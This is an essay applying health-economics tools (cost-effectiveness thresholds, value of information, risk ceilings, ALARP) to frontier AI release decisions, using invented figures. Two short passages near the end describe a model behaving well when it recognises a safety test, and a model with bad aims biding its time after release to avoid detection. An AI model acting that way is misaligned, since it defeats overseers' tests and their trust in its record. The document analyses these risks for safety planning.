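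In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which is the problem of correlated deaths again. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their view could lower the limits.

Including health benefits makes the results even less stable. Suppose AI would bring 10% growth and also halve the normal death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average. With γ = 2, the highest acceptable one-off risk of extinction rises from 4.9% to 29%, because longer lives don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. With infinite consumption in place of 10% growth, the limits are 7% without the longer lives and 30% with them. If society gives much more weight to the future, the limit without longer lives falls to 3% and the limit with them rises to 91%. A laboratory that expected its models to cure ageing could use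 the 91% figure to justify releasing them at almost any risk of extinction.

Jones's simplest model also leaves out options such as growing without AI or delaying AI to make it safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that extends Jones's paper, adds both. In one case, including 2% growth without AI cut the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause that reduced the yearly risk by a tenth made society better off under some assumptions about the curvature of utility and the future, and worse off under others. Jones agrees that his calculation applies only once waiting can no longer reduce the risk.

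A single release is a much smaller step than the ones in Jones's examples, and for small steps the curvature hardly matters. Since L is 6 today, a release that permanently raised everyone's consumption by 1% would justify at most one sixth of a percentage point of added extinction risk. This limit is the same for γ = 1 and γ = 2 because Jones chose both versions to fit an L of 6. His model is useful for showing how v should rise as people become richer, but he derived the 6 from the same official value of a statistical life, about $10 million, and extended it to extinction.

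### Learning from past decisions

One could instead infer v from companies' past release decisions. If a company released a model with an expected benefit of $2 billion and a 0.1% added probability of catastrophe, it acted as though v were below $2 trillion. If it withheld another model with the same risk and an expected benefit of $1 billion, it acted as though v were above $1 trillion. More decisions like these could narrow the range further.

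This would require the company's estimates of B and H at the time, which companies don't publish and may never have made. The company might also have released the model because of commercial pressure or because it believed the risk was zero, in which case we couldn't infer from the release how much it minds a catastrophe.

Even with perfect records, the method tends to justify whatever companies already do. A release gives only an upper limit on v, and a hold gives only a lower limit. If a company has never held back a model, its record contains only upper limits and is consistent with a v of zero. NICE, for example, took its original range from its own past decisions, and when Claxton and colleagues estimated what the money displaced, their figure was well below the bottom of that range. If they were right, NICE had been consistently approving treatments that took more health from other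 patients than they provided.

One also cannot simply borrow a value from another industry, because the choice of industry largely determines the answer. Values differ widely even within one health service. Cross and colleagues report that targeted measures to prevent heart disease typically cost less than £7,000 per QALY, and some save money, although they reach only some of the people who could benefit. For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE uses thresholds of £100,000 to £300,000. An analyst could find a precedent for almost any value in between. Consent also differs, because patients and airline passengers usually choose the risk and get much of the benefit, while someone killed by an engineered pathogen may never have used the model that helped to make it.

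### Who could set the harm value

Laboratories shouldn't set v, even though they have expertise that nobody else has. They profit from releases, while most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe are neither their customers nor their shareholders. An elected government has a better claim to set it. The British system usefully divides the work, with ministers setting the threshold while NICE controls its other methods and the evidence. A legislature could similarly set v and leave an independent body to estimate B and H.

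OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* accepts that ministers arguably should set the threshold, because it ought to reflect society's priorities. But it finds that Britain lacks a robust and transparent way for them to review evidence before changing it, and recommends independent advice, a predictable timetable and a clear statement of what each change is meant to achieve. An AI threshold would need these safeguards at least as much. The NHS threshold became part of a trade negotiation, and a government might similarly lower v to persuade a laboratory to build a data centre.

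Governments also abandon official values. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026), an American regulator, withdrew its 2024 guidance on the value of a statistical life, partly because the guidance appeared to inflate benefits to justify regulation. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises the EPA for no longer putting a money value on the benefits of cleaner air. An agency that stops doing this still has to trade lives against costs, but outsiders find it harder to see what value it places on a life.

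NICE's threshold displaces care for people in Britain, who can vote, but a national government's v would also affect people who can't vote there, because a catastrophe in one country could spread to all the others. Jones's model suggests that people in different countries would disagree about v even if they agreed on every fact. With γ = 2, L is 2.5 for someone with half the average American's consumption and 13 for someone with twice the average. If a release raised consumption by 5% for each percentage point of extinction risk, the poorer person should want it and the richer person should oppose it. An international agreement would have the strongest claim to set v, but none exists. For now, any v that one government sets will lack the consent of most of the people it affects.

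Even a contestable value would be useful if the government published it before a laboratory knew how a particular model had performed. Outsiders could check whether the laboratory had applied the same value to a popular model as to an obscure one. They could also see whether a disagreement was about the probability of a catastrophe or about how bad it would be. The laboratory could still skew its estimates of B and H, but it couldn't change the value without outsiders noticing.

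If nobody can agree on v, a laboratory can still publish B/H, the value of v at which its decision would change. For a release with a benefit of $2 billion and a 0.1% added probability of catastrophe, B/H is $2 trillion, or about 140,000 lives at the US value of a statistical life. People who disagree about the exact value of v could still agree that it is above $2 trillion for a catastrophe that kills a million people, and that the laboratory should withhold the model.

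## Deciding when the evidence is uncertain

Even if everyone accepted a harm value of $1 trillion per catastrophe, the laboratory in the invented release would not know which of its three probabilities was right. It thinks there is a 90% chance that releasing the model early would do more good than harm, and a 10% chance that it would do far more harm than good. Health services face a milder version of this problem whenever a trial leaves doubts about a drug. Many health economists think they should choose whichever option is better on average, however large the doubts.

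### The case for using the average

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. (Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.)

He assumes that the health service has to choose, because patients get the old treatment for as long as it puts off adopting a new one. He also counts a QALY that patients lose because the service adopted a poor treatment the same as one they lose because it rejected a good treatment. It then makes no difference which treatment doctors already use, a point that *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post about the paper, also stresses. If the service wants as much health as possible from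 its budget, it should therefore pick the treatment with the higher average net benefit.

A significance test violates these premises because it favours existing practice. The hypothetical treatment in the first section had an estimated net monetary benefit of £2,000 per patient at a threshold of £35,000. Suppose the standard error is £3,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −£3,900 to +£7,900, so a committee that insisted on significance would keep the old treatment. But the new one has about a 75% chance of being better, and the committee would give up an expected £20 million of net benefit for every 10,000 patients. If the new treatment had been in use first, the same test on the same evidence would have led the committee to keep it.

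In a companion letter, *Bayesian Approaches to the Value of Information*, Claxton (1999) calls the usual significance levels arbitrary and criticises regulators for demanding the same standard of evidence for every drug, regardless of how many patients could benefit or what further research would cost. In his view, uncertainty should affect how much more evidence to collect, but not which option to choose in the meantime.

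*Decision curve analysis*, a 2023 paper on evaluating medical prediction models, partly defends significance tests. Analysts compare only reasonable options, and they often use such tests to establish which options are reasonable. Nobody would calculate the net benefit of a drug that had never been shown to work. This point matters more for AI than for medicine, where trials have normally established that a drug works and is tolerably safe by the time NICE compares its costs and benefits. A frontier model reaches the release decision without having passed any equivalent test, so the net-benefit calculation has to establish whether the model works and is tolerably safe, as well as weigh its benefits against its harms.

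### When a health service can ignore risk

Using the average also requires the health service to be risk-neutral, meaning it values a guaranteed gain of 1 QALY the same as an even chance of 0 or 2. Barnsley, Cubi-Molla and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty and Risk in HTA Decision Making*, argue that this is reasonable for the NHS because, like an insurer, it makes so many decisions that the treatments that turn out worse than expected roughly cancel out those that turn out better. Any financial loss is also spread across so many taxpayers that each hardly notices it.

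NICE is more cautious than this: it tells its committees to be warier of a treatment when its cost-effectiveness is less certain. Barnsley and colleagues think the committees should stop doing so. The Pharmaceutical Oncology Initiative commissioned their paper, and the conclusion would help companies that sell cancer drugs with thin evidence. One of the two former committee members they interviewed said that members sometimes ignored uncertainty when they liked the way a decision was going and brought it up more when they didn't, which a fixed rule would at least prevent.

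The other condition concerns reversibility. If the NHS can easily drop a disappointing drug, the only harm from the mistake is to patients in the meantime. If it can't, perhaps because hospitals have already invested in new equipment, the analyst has to add the cost of being stuck with the drug. Barnsley and colleagues think this cost belongs in the calculation but doesn't justify a general aversion to uncertainty.

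### Solving the invented release

The table works out the invented release, with a benefit of $2.15 billion and a harm value of $1 trillion.

| Added probability of catastrophe | Weight | Value of harm | Net benefit of release | Weight × net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6 | $0.1 billion | +$2.05 billion | +$1.23 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | $1 billion | +$1.15 billion | +$0.345 billion |
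| 3% | 0.1 | $30 billion | −$27.85 billion | −$2.785 billion |
| **Average: 0.336%** | | **$3.36 billion** | | **−$1.21 billion** |

The expected net benefit of release is −$1.21 billion, so the laboratory should hold the model for three months, even though release is better in the first two cases, which together have a 90% probability. Holding the model by mistake would deprive people of at most about $2 billion of benefit, whereas releasing it by mistake would cause an expected loss of nearly $28 billion.

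A significance test would not help here, because its result would depend on the laboratory's default. If the laboratory had to be 95% sure that the alternative was better before departing from its default, the same evidence would lead it to keep whichever default it started with, whether that was to hold the model or release it.

The 3% case contributes $3 billion of the $3.36 billion in expected harm. The decision changes if the weight on that case falls below about 5.9%, with the other two weights kept in a ratio of two to one. It also changes if the probability of catastrophe in that case is below about 1.8% instead of 3%, or if the harm from a catastrophe is valued at less than about $640 billion.

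These changes are small compared with the disagreements among real experts. The release decision could depend on how many experts the laboratory consults. With 16 experts instead of the original ten, split ten, five and one among the three probabilities, the expected harm would be $2.25 billion and the laboratory should still hold the model back. With 19, split twelve, six and one, the expected harm would be $1.96 billion and the laboratory should release the model.

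### Acceptability curves

Health economists usually present this kind of uncertainty as a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve, which shows the probability that a treatment has the higher net benefit at each value of λ. To draw one, an analyst simulates the costs and effects thousands of times and, for each λ, calculates the share of simulations in which the treatment has the higher net benefit. Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs (2004), in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, point out that the curve can take many shapes besides the smooth rise from 0 towards 1 that textbooks tend to show.

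The curve for the invented release has v in place of λ, and goes down in steps.

| Harm value (v) | Probability that release is better | Option with the higher expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Below $72 billion | 100% | Release |
| $72 billion to $640 billion | 90% | Release |
| $640 billion to $2.15 trillion | 90% | Hold |
| $2.15 trillion to $21.5 trillion | 60% | Hold |
| Above $21.5 trillion | 0% | Hold |

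The decision changes at $640 billion, but the curve doesn't change there. Someone who looked only at the middle column would keep releasing the model until v reached $21.5 trillion, more than 30 times the correct threshold. The curve shows how often release is better but not by how much. If the worst probability were 30% instead of 3%, the curve at $1 trillion would still be at 90%, but the expected net benefit would fall from −$1.21 billion to about −$28 billion.

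In medicine, choosing the option that is more likely to be better often does little damage, because the possible gains and losses are of similar size and that option is usually also better on average. When one possible outcome is a catastrophe, the option more likely to be better can be worse on average. A laboratory could therefore truthfully say it was "90% confident" that its model's benefits exceeded the risks and still make a bad decision by releasing it.

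*Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* compares the acceptability curve with several alternatives. One is the expected loss curve, which shows how far each option falls short, on average, of whichever option turns out to be best. At $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $2.8 billion for release and $1.6 billion for holding. An outsider can see from these figures that holding is the better choice but may well turn out to be a mistake.

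### Why catastrophes don't average out

AI releases meet Claxton's conditions much less well than medicines do. Suppose a laboratory made 20 releases like the invented one, each with an independent 0.336% chance of causing a catastrophe. With a probability of 93.5%, nothing would go wrong and people would gain $43 billion. Otherwise, at least one catastrophe would occur, costing more than 20 times the gains from all the releases. The expected total is a loss of about $24 billion, but no actual series of releases would end near that figure. Most laboratories would see only successes and might conclude that the rule had been too strict.

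The releases wouldn't be independent either. If the laboratory's tests miss a dangerous tendency in one model, they will probably miss it in the next. If the true probability is 3% every time, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 releases is 46%. Barnsley and colleagues recognise a similar problem in health care. Chance errors in trials cancel out over many drugs, but analysts may systematically overestimate how long drugs keep working after their trials end, and those errors would accumulate.

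How much weight to give to risk also depends on who bears the loss. Barnsley and colleagues quote a UK Treasury approximation for the extra amount people should pay to avoid a financial risk: its variance divided by twice their total income. For a 0.336% chance that the world loses $1 trillion out of an annual income of about $110 trillion, the formula gives about $15 million, which is trivial next to the $3.36 billion of expected harm. If the possible loss were $55 trillion, it would add a quarter to the expected harm. So if the loss is purely financial and everyone shares it, a possible $1 trillion catastrophe is no reason to stop deciding by expected value, but a much larger one is.

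People can't share out deaths as they can some other losses, because each person who dies loses everything. Later gains can't make up for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to enjoy them. Being able to withdraw a model doesn't solve the problem either, because even a laboratory that can do so within minutes can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out with it.

In the invented release, these considerations only strengthen the case for holding it back. They matter more when a release's average net benefit narrowly passes the threshold but a risk-averse society might still want to refuse it. Sendi, Matter-Walstra and Schwenkglenks (2021), in *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, try to account for such caution by dividing a treatment's expected net benefit by a measure of how far the result could fall below an acceptable level.

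Their example is palbociclib, a breast-cancer drug that costs about 301,000 Swiss francs per QALY when added to letrozole. On the average alone, a health service should pay for it only if λ is above that figure. If the acceptable level is the average result for letrozole alone, λ has to exceed 363,000 francs. Another definition of the acceptable level that Sendi and colleagues consider gives 209,600 francs, so the supposedly cautious method can accept the drug at a lower λ than the average does. With a third definition, the drug never passes. The method also fails for a release decision in which net benefit is measured relative to a hold, because holding then has zero net benefit and no possible shortfall, and the method would have to divide zero by zero. Giving larger catastrophes more than proportionally greater weight would be simpler and easier for outsiders to check.

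### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The invented release has only one size of catastrophe. Real catastrophes could be of almost any size, and in 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this can stop the calculation from giving a usable answer. Writing about climate change, he argued that the amount society should be willing to give up to avoid a catastrophe can be infinite, even if the catastrophe is very unlikely. He called this the dismal theorem.

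Weitzman's result relies on two assumptions. The first is that we have to use limited past data to estimate how widely outcomes can vary. Allowing for our uncertainty about that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely and gives the distribution a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. The second is a common formula for well-being, in which the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. In the tail, the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so the average value of a dollar is infinite.

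A simpler series, with invented figures, shows how a fat tail can have this effect. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is $1 billion of expected harm. If each tenfold increase in size makes a catastrophe only five times less likely, a $10 trillion catastrophe adds $2 billion, a $100 trillion one adds $4 billion, and the total grows without limit. If each tenfold increase instead made a catastrophe 20 times less likely, the amounts would be $1 billion, $0.5 billion, $0.25 billion and so on, and the total would never exceed $2 billion.

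If the tail of AI risk is fat enough to make the expected harm infinite, the laboratory would have to withhold every model that made a catastrophe even slightly more likely, however useful the model was. But withholding a model could also have infinite expected harm, since the model might have helped to prevent a pandemic or a catastrophe caused by another AI. The rule would then give no answer, because the laboratory would have to subtract one infinity from another.

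William Nordhaus, another economist who works on climate change, replied that the theorem depends on both of Weitzman's assumptions and that the one about well-being is implausible, because people don't give up everything they have to remove a tiny risk of ruin. Robert Pindyck added that once there is a limit on the value of an extra dollar, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. Society also faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend everything it has on each of them.

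Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinity comes from the formula, because even extinction, the worst thing that could happen to humanity, has a finite value under any v a government could write down. But Weitzman anticipated that a limit would remove the infinity, and thought the answer would then depend heavily on where the limit was set. In the series with the fat tail, a laboratory that ignored everything above $1 trillion would count $1 billion of expected harm, and a benefit of $2.15 billion would justify release. If it also counted the $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $3 billion and it should hold. Counting every step up to $100,000 trillion, close to the value calculated earlier for human extinction, would raise the expected harm to $63 billion. A laboratory should therefore publish the largest catastrophe it has counted, and how the result changes if it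 counts a larger one.

### Using a range of probabilities

The laboratory might also refuse to put a single weight on the 3% case, since nobody knows how often safety tests miss something important. If it says only that the weight is between 2% and 10%, and keeps the other two cases in the ratio of two to one, the expected net benefit of release ranges from +$1.16 billion to −$1.21 billion.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for such cases, known as maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker works out the lowest expected value of each option over the whole range of probabilities and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. The lowest expected value of release is −$1.21 billion and the value of holding is always zero, so under this rule the laboratory should hold.

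This rule is attractive because the laboratory doesn't have to pretend to know more than it does. However, it makes the decision depend entirely on the pessimistic end of the range. Anyone who can persuade the laboratory that the weight might be 6% can stop the release, however strong the evidence that it is really 2%. The rule favours holding only because the example gives holding no bad case. If software maintainers urgently needed the model to repair flaws that attackers had already found, the laboratory would have to compare two bad cases.

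*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions a related approach, Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that performs acceptably on several measures in most of them. The approach is largely untested for decisions about frontier AI. It would probably favour staged release, which limits the damage if a model proves harmful but gives up some of the benefit if it proves safe.

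### Risk ceilings

A laboratory could avoid estimating B and v by adopting a risk ceiling, a fixed limit on the probability of severe harm. Many dangerous industries already have one, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

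A ceiling has some advantages over a net-benefit threshold. A company can't use an optimistic estimate of benefit to justify exceeding the ceiling, and a ceiling set in advance keeps the company from deciding afterwards that the risk it found was acceptable. Regulators can also use ceilings to protect particular people. American oil and gas facilities, for example, face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

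Borrowing a ceiling from another industry is no easier than borrowing v. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 100,000 times looser than the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The Dutch nuclear regulator lowers its ceiling with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 100 times as many people has to be 10,000 times less likely. This is risk-averse, because the regulator accepts 100 times fewer expected deaths from the larger accident. For the roughly 70,000 deaths that $1 trillion represents, the formula gives a ceiling of about 2 in 10 trillion a year. Even in the invented release's most favourable case, its risk would be hundreds of millions of times higher than that.

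A ceiling does not remove the uncertainty about H either. Under an invented ceiling of 1% per release, the invented release would pass on its average estimate of 0.336%, even though there is a 10% chance that the true probability is 3%. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with this by requiring companies to leave a safety margin for errors in their estimates. With a threefold margin, the estimate would have to be below 0.333%, so the release would narrowly fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies' own frameworks often have no such margin.

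A ceiling on each release also doesn't limit the total risk. Twenty releases at exactly 1% would add up to an 18% chance of catastrophe. American regulators of rocket launches replaced three separate ceilings, for debris, toxic gas and blast, with a single ceiling about equal to their sum. An AI ceiling would similarly have to cover all of a company's releases over a year, or preferably the whole industry's.

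Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable for a ceiling alone to settle a release decision. They recommend using ceilings mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would work out which dangerous abilities would push the risk above the ceiling without further safeguards, and then test its models for those abilities. Later proposals cited in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* would similarly tie capability thresholds to numerical tiers of risk. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but the quality of the thresholds then depends on a calculation that outsiders seldom see.

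### The trade-off inside a ceiling

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* claims that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. It cites an international standard on risk assessment and argues that the method struggles with public goods and with harms that nobody can quantify.

This is partly true. A net-benefit calculation leaves out harms the analyst can't put a value on, such as a loss of trust in elections, and one doubtful weight can determine the result, as the invented release shows. But a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe leaves out the same harms and depends on the same doubtful weight.

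A ceiling also contains a trade-off between benefit and harm, though nobody has to state it. Koessler and colleagues note that safety regulators often say benefits are irrelevant once a risk is above the ceiling. They think this holds only when a regulator is applying a ceiling, and that a regulator setting one should always consider benefits. A ceiling of zero would forbid nearly everything, and any figure above zero means that someone has judged that much risk to be worth accepting. Maritime regulators made this judgement explicit by working out how much benefit to society would outweigh one death, which is the same kind of figure as v. They took their figure from aviation and measured benefit by companies' revenues, which would miss many of the benefits of AI.

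Decisions made under a ceiling also imply values of v. Suppose the ceiling is 0.1%. A laboratory that refuses to release a model with a benefit of $200 billion because the risk is just above the ceiling acts as though avoiding a catastrophe were worth at least $200 trillion. If it then releases a model with a benefit of $10 million because the risk is just below the ceiling, it acts as though avoiding a catastrophe were worth less than $10 billion, or about 700 lives. Nobody could defend both values at once, and the second decision is more troubling because it shows that a ceiling alone allows a laboratory to take a serious risk for almost no benefit.

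### Combining a ceiling with a cost test

British safety regulation has long combined the two approaches. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If the risk is below a much lower limit, the operator need do little more. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The nuclear industry uses this framework, which grew out of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, so weighing costs against benefits can have a place in safety-critical decisions.

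The ALARP test compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents. Suppose the laboratory in the invented release could add a filter that halved the probability of catastrophe in all three cases but reduced the benefit by a tenth, or $215 million. The filter would remove $1.68 billion of expected harm, so the test would require the laboratory to add it. The release would then have a net benefit of $1.935 billion − $1.68 billion = $255 million, and the laboratory could go ahead.

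But in the 3% case the tests have missed something, and a filter may not stop a danger its designers don't know about. If the filter halves only the two lower probabilities, it removes $180 million of expected harm. On a plain comparison of costs and benefits, the laboratory would leave it out. Under ALARP the laboratory would probably have to add it anyway, because its $215 million cost is not grossly disproportionate to $180 million. The net benefit would be about −$1.25 billion, so the laboratory should still hold.

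ALARP can't replace the net-benefit rule, because an operator can pass the test by adding every reasonable safeguard to an activity that isn't worth its remaining risk. A combined rule for AI would require the laboratory to add safeguards until the cost of the next one was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed, hold the model if the remaining probability of catastrophe was above the ceiling, and otherwise release it only if B − vH was positive. The ceiling would matter most when the claimed benefit was very large. At a v of $1 trillion, a laboratory that expected its model to bring $100 billion of medical progress could justify almost a 10% chance of catastrophe on net benefit alone, but a 1% ceiling would block the release.

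Critics say the ALARP test is vague and can stifle innovation, and "grossly disproportionate" does leave a lot of room for argument. A regulator could make the test less vague by publishing a number, for example by requiring laboratories to add any safeguard that costs less than three times the harm it prevents. A ceiling on risk will also eventually block a release that would have been worth the risk, so whoever sets it should say how large a benefit they are prepared to lose.

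## Holding a model to learn more

In the hypothetical release, the laboratory holds its model for three months because of a danger that has only a 10% chance of being real. If the danger isn't real, people needlessly lose between $1.15 billion and $2.05 billion of net benefit. The laboratory could spend those months investigating whether it is real, and health economists have a method for estimating what the answer would be worth before anyone does the research.

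### Perfect information

The expected value of perfect information is the average gain from learning the truth before making a decision:

value of perfect information = average value of the best option in each case − value of the option that is best on average

If the laboratory knew which case was true, it would release the model in the 0.01% and 0.1% cases and hold it in the 3% case. On average, this would be worth

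0.6 × $2.05 billion + 0.3 × $1.15 billion + 0.1 × $0 = $1.575 billion

Without the information, the laboratory holds the model, which is worth zero. Perfect information is therefore worth about $1.58 billion.

No study can be worth more than that for the decision on this release. Griffin (2010), in *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*, uses this kind of figure as a first check on whether to do research at all. If even perfect information would be worth less than a study costs, the health service should decide on the evidence it has. She multiplies the value per patient by the number of patients whose treatment the evidence would affect, because one study can inform any number of decisions. Similarly, if the laboratory found a fault in its safety tests, it could correct it for every later model, and the $1.58 billion does not include that benefit.

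The calculation can also help a laboratory choose what to study. Suppose the laboratory ruled out the 0.1% case but still gave the 3% case a weight of 0.1. The expected net benefit of release would be −$0.94 billion and the laboratory would still hold the model, so research that only distinguished the two safer cases would be worth nothing. Finding out whether the 3% case was true would be worth the full $1.58 billion. Griffin warns that analysts can give too much weight to the uncertainties that are easiest to express as probabilities. A laboratory might similarly spend its three months measuring hacking ability more precisely, even though its decision depends on whether its tests have missed something.

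### The value of an imperfect test

The expected value of sample information is the average gain from deciding after seeing a particular study's results, allowing for the chance that they are wrong. The study is worth doing if this gain exceeds its cost.

Suppose the laboratory can run a test that raises an alarm 80% of the time if the 3% case is true and 10% of the time if it isn't.

| Result | Chance of this result | Probability that the 3% case is true | Expected net benefit of release |
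|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 17% | 47% | −$12.2 billion |
| No alarm | 83% | 2.4% | +$1.04 billion |

The laboratory should hold the model after an alarm and release it otherwise. This yields $1.04 billion 83% of the time and nothing the rest of the time, so the test is worth about $0.86 billion. If the test takes one of the three months, and benefit and danger both build up evenly over time, the value falls by a third, to $0.57 billion. That is still much better than holding the model for three months and learning nothing.

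The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If the test caught the 3% case only 49% of the time, that case would still have a probability of 5.9% when there was no alarm, which is where the decision changes from release to hold. At any lower detection rate, the laboratory should hold the model whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. False alarms matter much less, because a mistaken hold does much less harm than a mistaken release. A test with 80% detection would be worth something even if it gave a false alarm 60% of the time.

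This is why it matters whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose the laboratory measured the 80% detection rate on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and that a dangerous frontier model would recognise the test half the time and behave well. The true detection rate would then be 40%. A laboratory that knew this would hold the model, but one that still believed the 80% figure would release it whenever the test raised no alarm. Its average loss would be about $250 million (ignoring the month's delay), so it would have done better without the test.

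### Research before or after adoption

A health service has two options between adopting a treatment and rejecting it. It can pay for the treatment only for patients in a study ("only in research"), or for everyone eligible while the manufacturer collects more evidence ("approval with research"). NICE's version of the second option is managed access, in which the NHS funds a promising drug for a limited time and NICE then decides again.

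NICE did this in 2017 with olaratumab, a drug for advanced soft tissue sarcoma, a rare group of cancers. In a trial of 133 patients, half of those given the drug with chemotherapy lived for more than 26.5 months, compared with 14.7 months for chemotherapy alone. This was a remarkable improvement, but the trial was small. The Cancer Drugs Fund, a separate NHS budget, paid for olaratumab while a larger trial finished. In January 2019 that trial, of 509 patients, showed almost no difference: 20.4 months with the drug and 19.7 without it. European regulators advised doctors not to start new patients on it, and the drug lost its European licence later that year.

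The NHS had spent more than a year paying for a drug that apparently didn't work. But it could stop paying, and because the larger trial was already under way, the approval didn't prevent anyone from discovering the mistake.

Griffin explains why approval often does hinder further research. Once a health service pays for a drug, the manufacturer has little reason to test it further. Doctors may also think it unethical to assign patients at random to an older treatment when the new one is available. She and her colleagues therefore propose subtracting the value of the lost information from the benefit of approval. Rejection can prevent research too, since rare side effects may appear only when many people take a drug.

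A health service that reverses an approval may also lose credibility, in addition to whatever money hospitals have already spent. Waiting preserves the chance to avoid these losses, and economists call the value of that chance the option value of delay. Griffin weighs this value against the health that patients lose while they wait.

### When a release can't be undone

An AI laboratory can also run its test before or during release. The table compares these choices for the invented release, using the same one-month test. The right-hand column uses a lower weight of 0.04 for the 3% case and keeps the weights of the other two cases in a ratio of two to one.

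| Choice | Net benefit if the 3% case has a weight of 0.1 | Net benefit if it has a weight of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | −$1.21 billion | +$0.57 billion |
| Release now, test for a month, withdraw after an alarm | +$0.17 billion | +$1.05 billion |
| Hold for a month and test, then release if there is no alarm | +$0.57 billion | +$0.86 billion |
| Hold for three months | $0 | $0 |

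With a weight of 0.1, the laboratory should test first, whether or not it can withdraw the model after release. With a weight of 0.04, if it can withdraw the model, it should release it now and test it at the same time, as NICE did with olaratumab. If it can't, it should wait for the result, even though immediate release has a positive expected net benefit. The option value of waiting is $0.86 billion minus $0.57 billion, or about $290 million. A laboratory using the rule B − vH > 0 will miss this value if the only alternative it considers is a three-month hold.

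Anthropic, for example, temporarily withdrew its model Mythos 5 in 2026 because of American export controls, and later restored access for some American organisations (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists both announcements). A laboratory that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model, so it needs more evidence before release than one that offers the same model through an app. The table also understates the risk of irreversible release, because it stops at three months and a downloadable model would keep adding risk after that, whatever the laboratory learned.

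Withdrawing a model has harms that the table leaves out. Businesses that have built products on the model lose them, and a laboratory with angry customers may find reasons to doubt a warning about the model.

The choice is harder when evidence can come only from use. Suppose no test before release can detect the 3% case, but a month of public use might. That month has an expected net benefit of −$0.40 billion, so releasing the model to learn more is worthwhile only if use would reveal the danger in time for the laboratory to withdraw the model at least 65% of the time. This is plausible for a model that causes many small accidents before a large one, but much less so for a danger that gives no warning.

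Months of good behaviour may not be enough either. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, that a model with bad aims could decide it couldn't risk getting caught, and behave well long after its public release. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. When it assessed Mythos Preview, it gave its earlier models' good record less weight than usual because the jump in capability was larger than before.

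### When the probabilities are only ranges

All these figures assume that the laboratory can assign a single probability to each case. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, analyzes the situation where the evidence supports only a range. The answer can then depend on whether one calculates the usual value of information for every set of probabilities in the range, or its value to someone who follows a particular rule for acting on ranges, such as maxmin.

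If the weight on the 3% case in the invented release is between 2% and 10%, perfect information is worth $0.56 billion at 2% and $1.58 billion at 10%. It is worth the most, about $1.65 billion, at 5.9%, where release and holding are equally good. Iskandar proves that the value of perfect information is always lowest at one end of the range but can be highest somewhere in between. An analyst who tried only the most optimistic and most pessimistic assumptions could therefore underestimate what research is worth.

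His main example is a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. With one reasonable set of assumptions, perfect information is worth £329 per patient. Across all mixtures of 12 such sets, it is worth between £84 and £514, although none of the 12 gives more than £349 by itself. If research were worthwhile only above £250 per patient, the single figure would seem to justify it, but the question would still be open because the range extends below £250. The choice of treatment also changes within the range.

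Under maxmin, perfect information in this example is worth £189 per patient. In other cases the maxmin value can be above the usual range. Suppose one option gains 1 in the first of two states of the world and loses 1 in the second, another option does the reverse, and nothing is known about which state is more likely. The usual value of perfect information is at most 1. Under maxmin, each option guarantees −1 and perfect information guarantees +1, so the information is worth 2. A very cautious decision-maker may therefore pay more for research than any set of probabilities would justify. This doesn't happen in the invented release, where holding is a safe option and maxmin gives the same $1.58 billion as the top of the range.

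The case for the one-month test also depends on where the weight falls in the range from 2% to 10%. If the laboratory can't withdraw the model once it is out, testing first is the best choice for any weight between about 2.8% and 22%, which covers all but the bottom of that range. Below 2.8%, the laboratory should release the model without waiting, and above 22%, it shouldn't release the model even if the test raises no alarm.

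### A head start for defenders

Staged release provides some of the model's benefit while the laboratory learns more. Suppose that, during the month of testing, selected users get a fifth of the benefit of a public release and create a twentieth of the risk. This adds about $87 million to the value of the test, raising it from $0.57 billion to $0.66 billion. The selected users may also notice faults that the laboratory missed, but they provide little evidence about misuse because the laboratory chose them for being unlikely to misuse the model.

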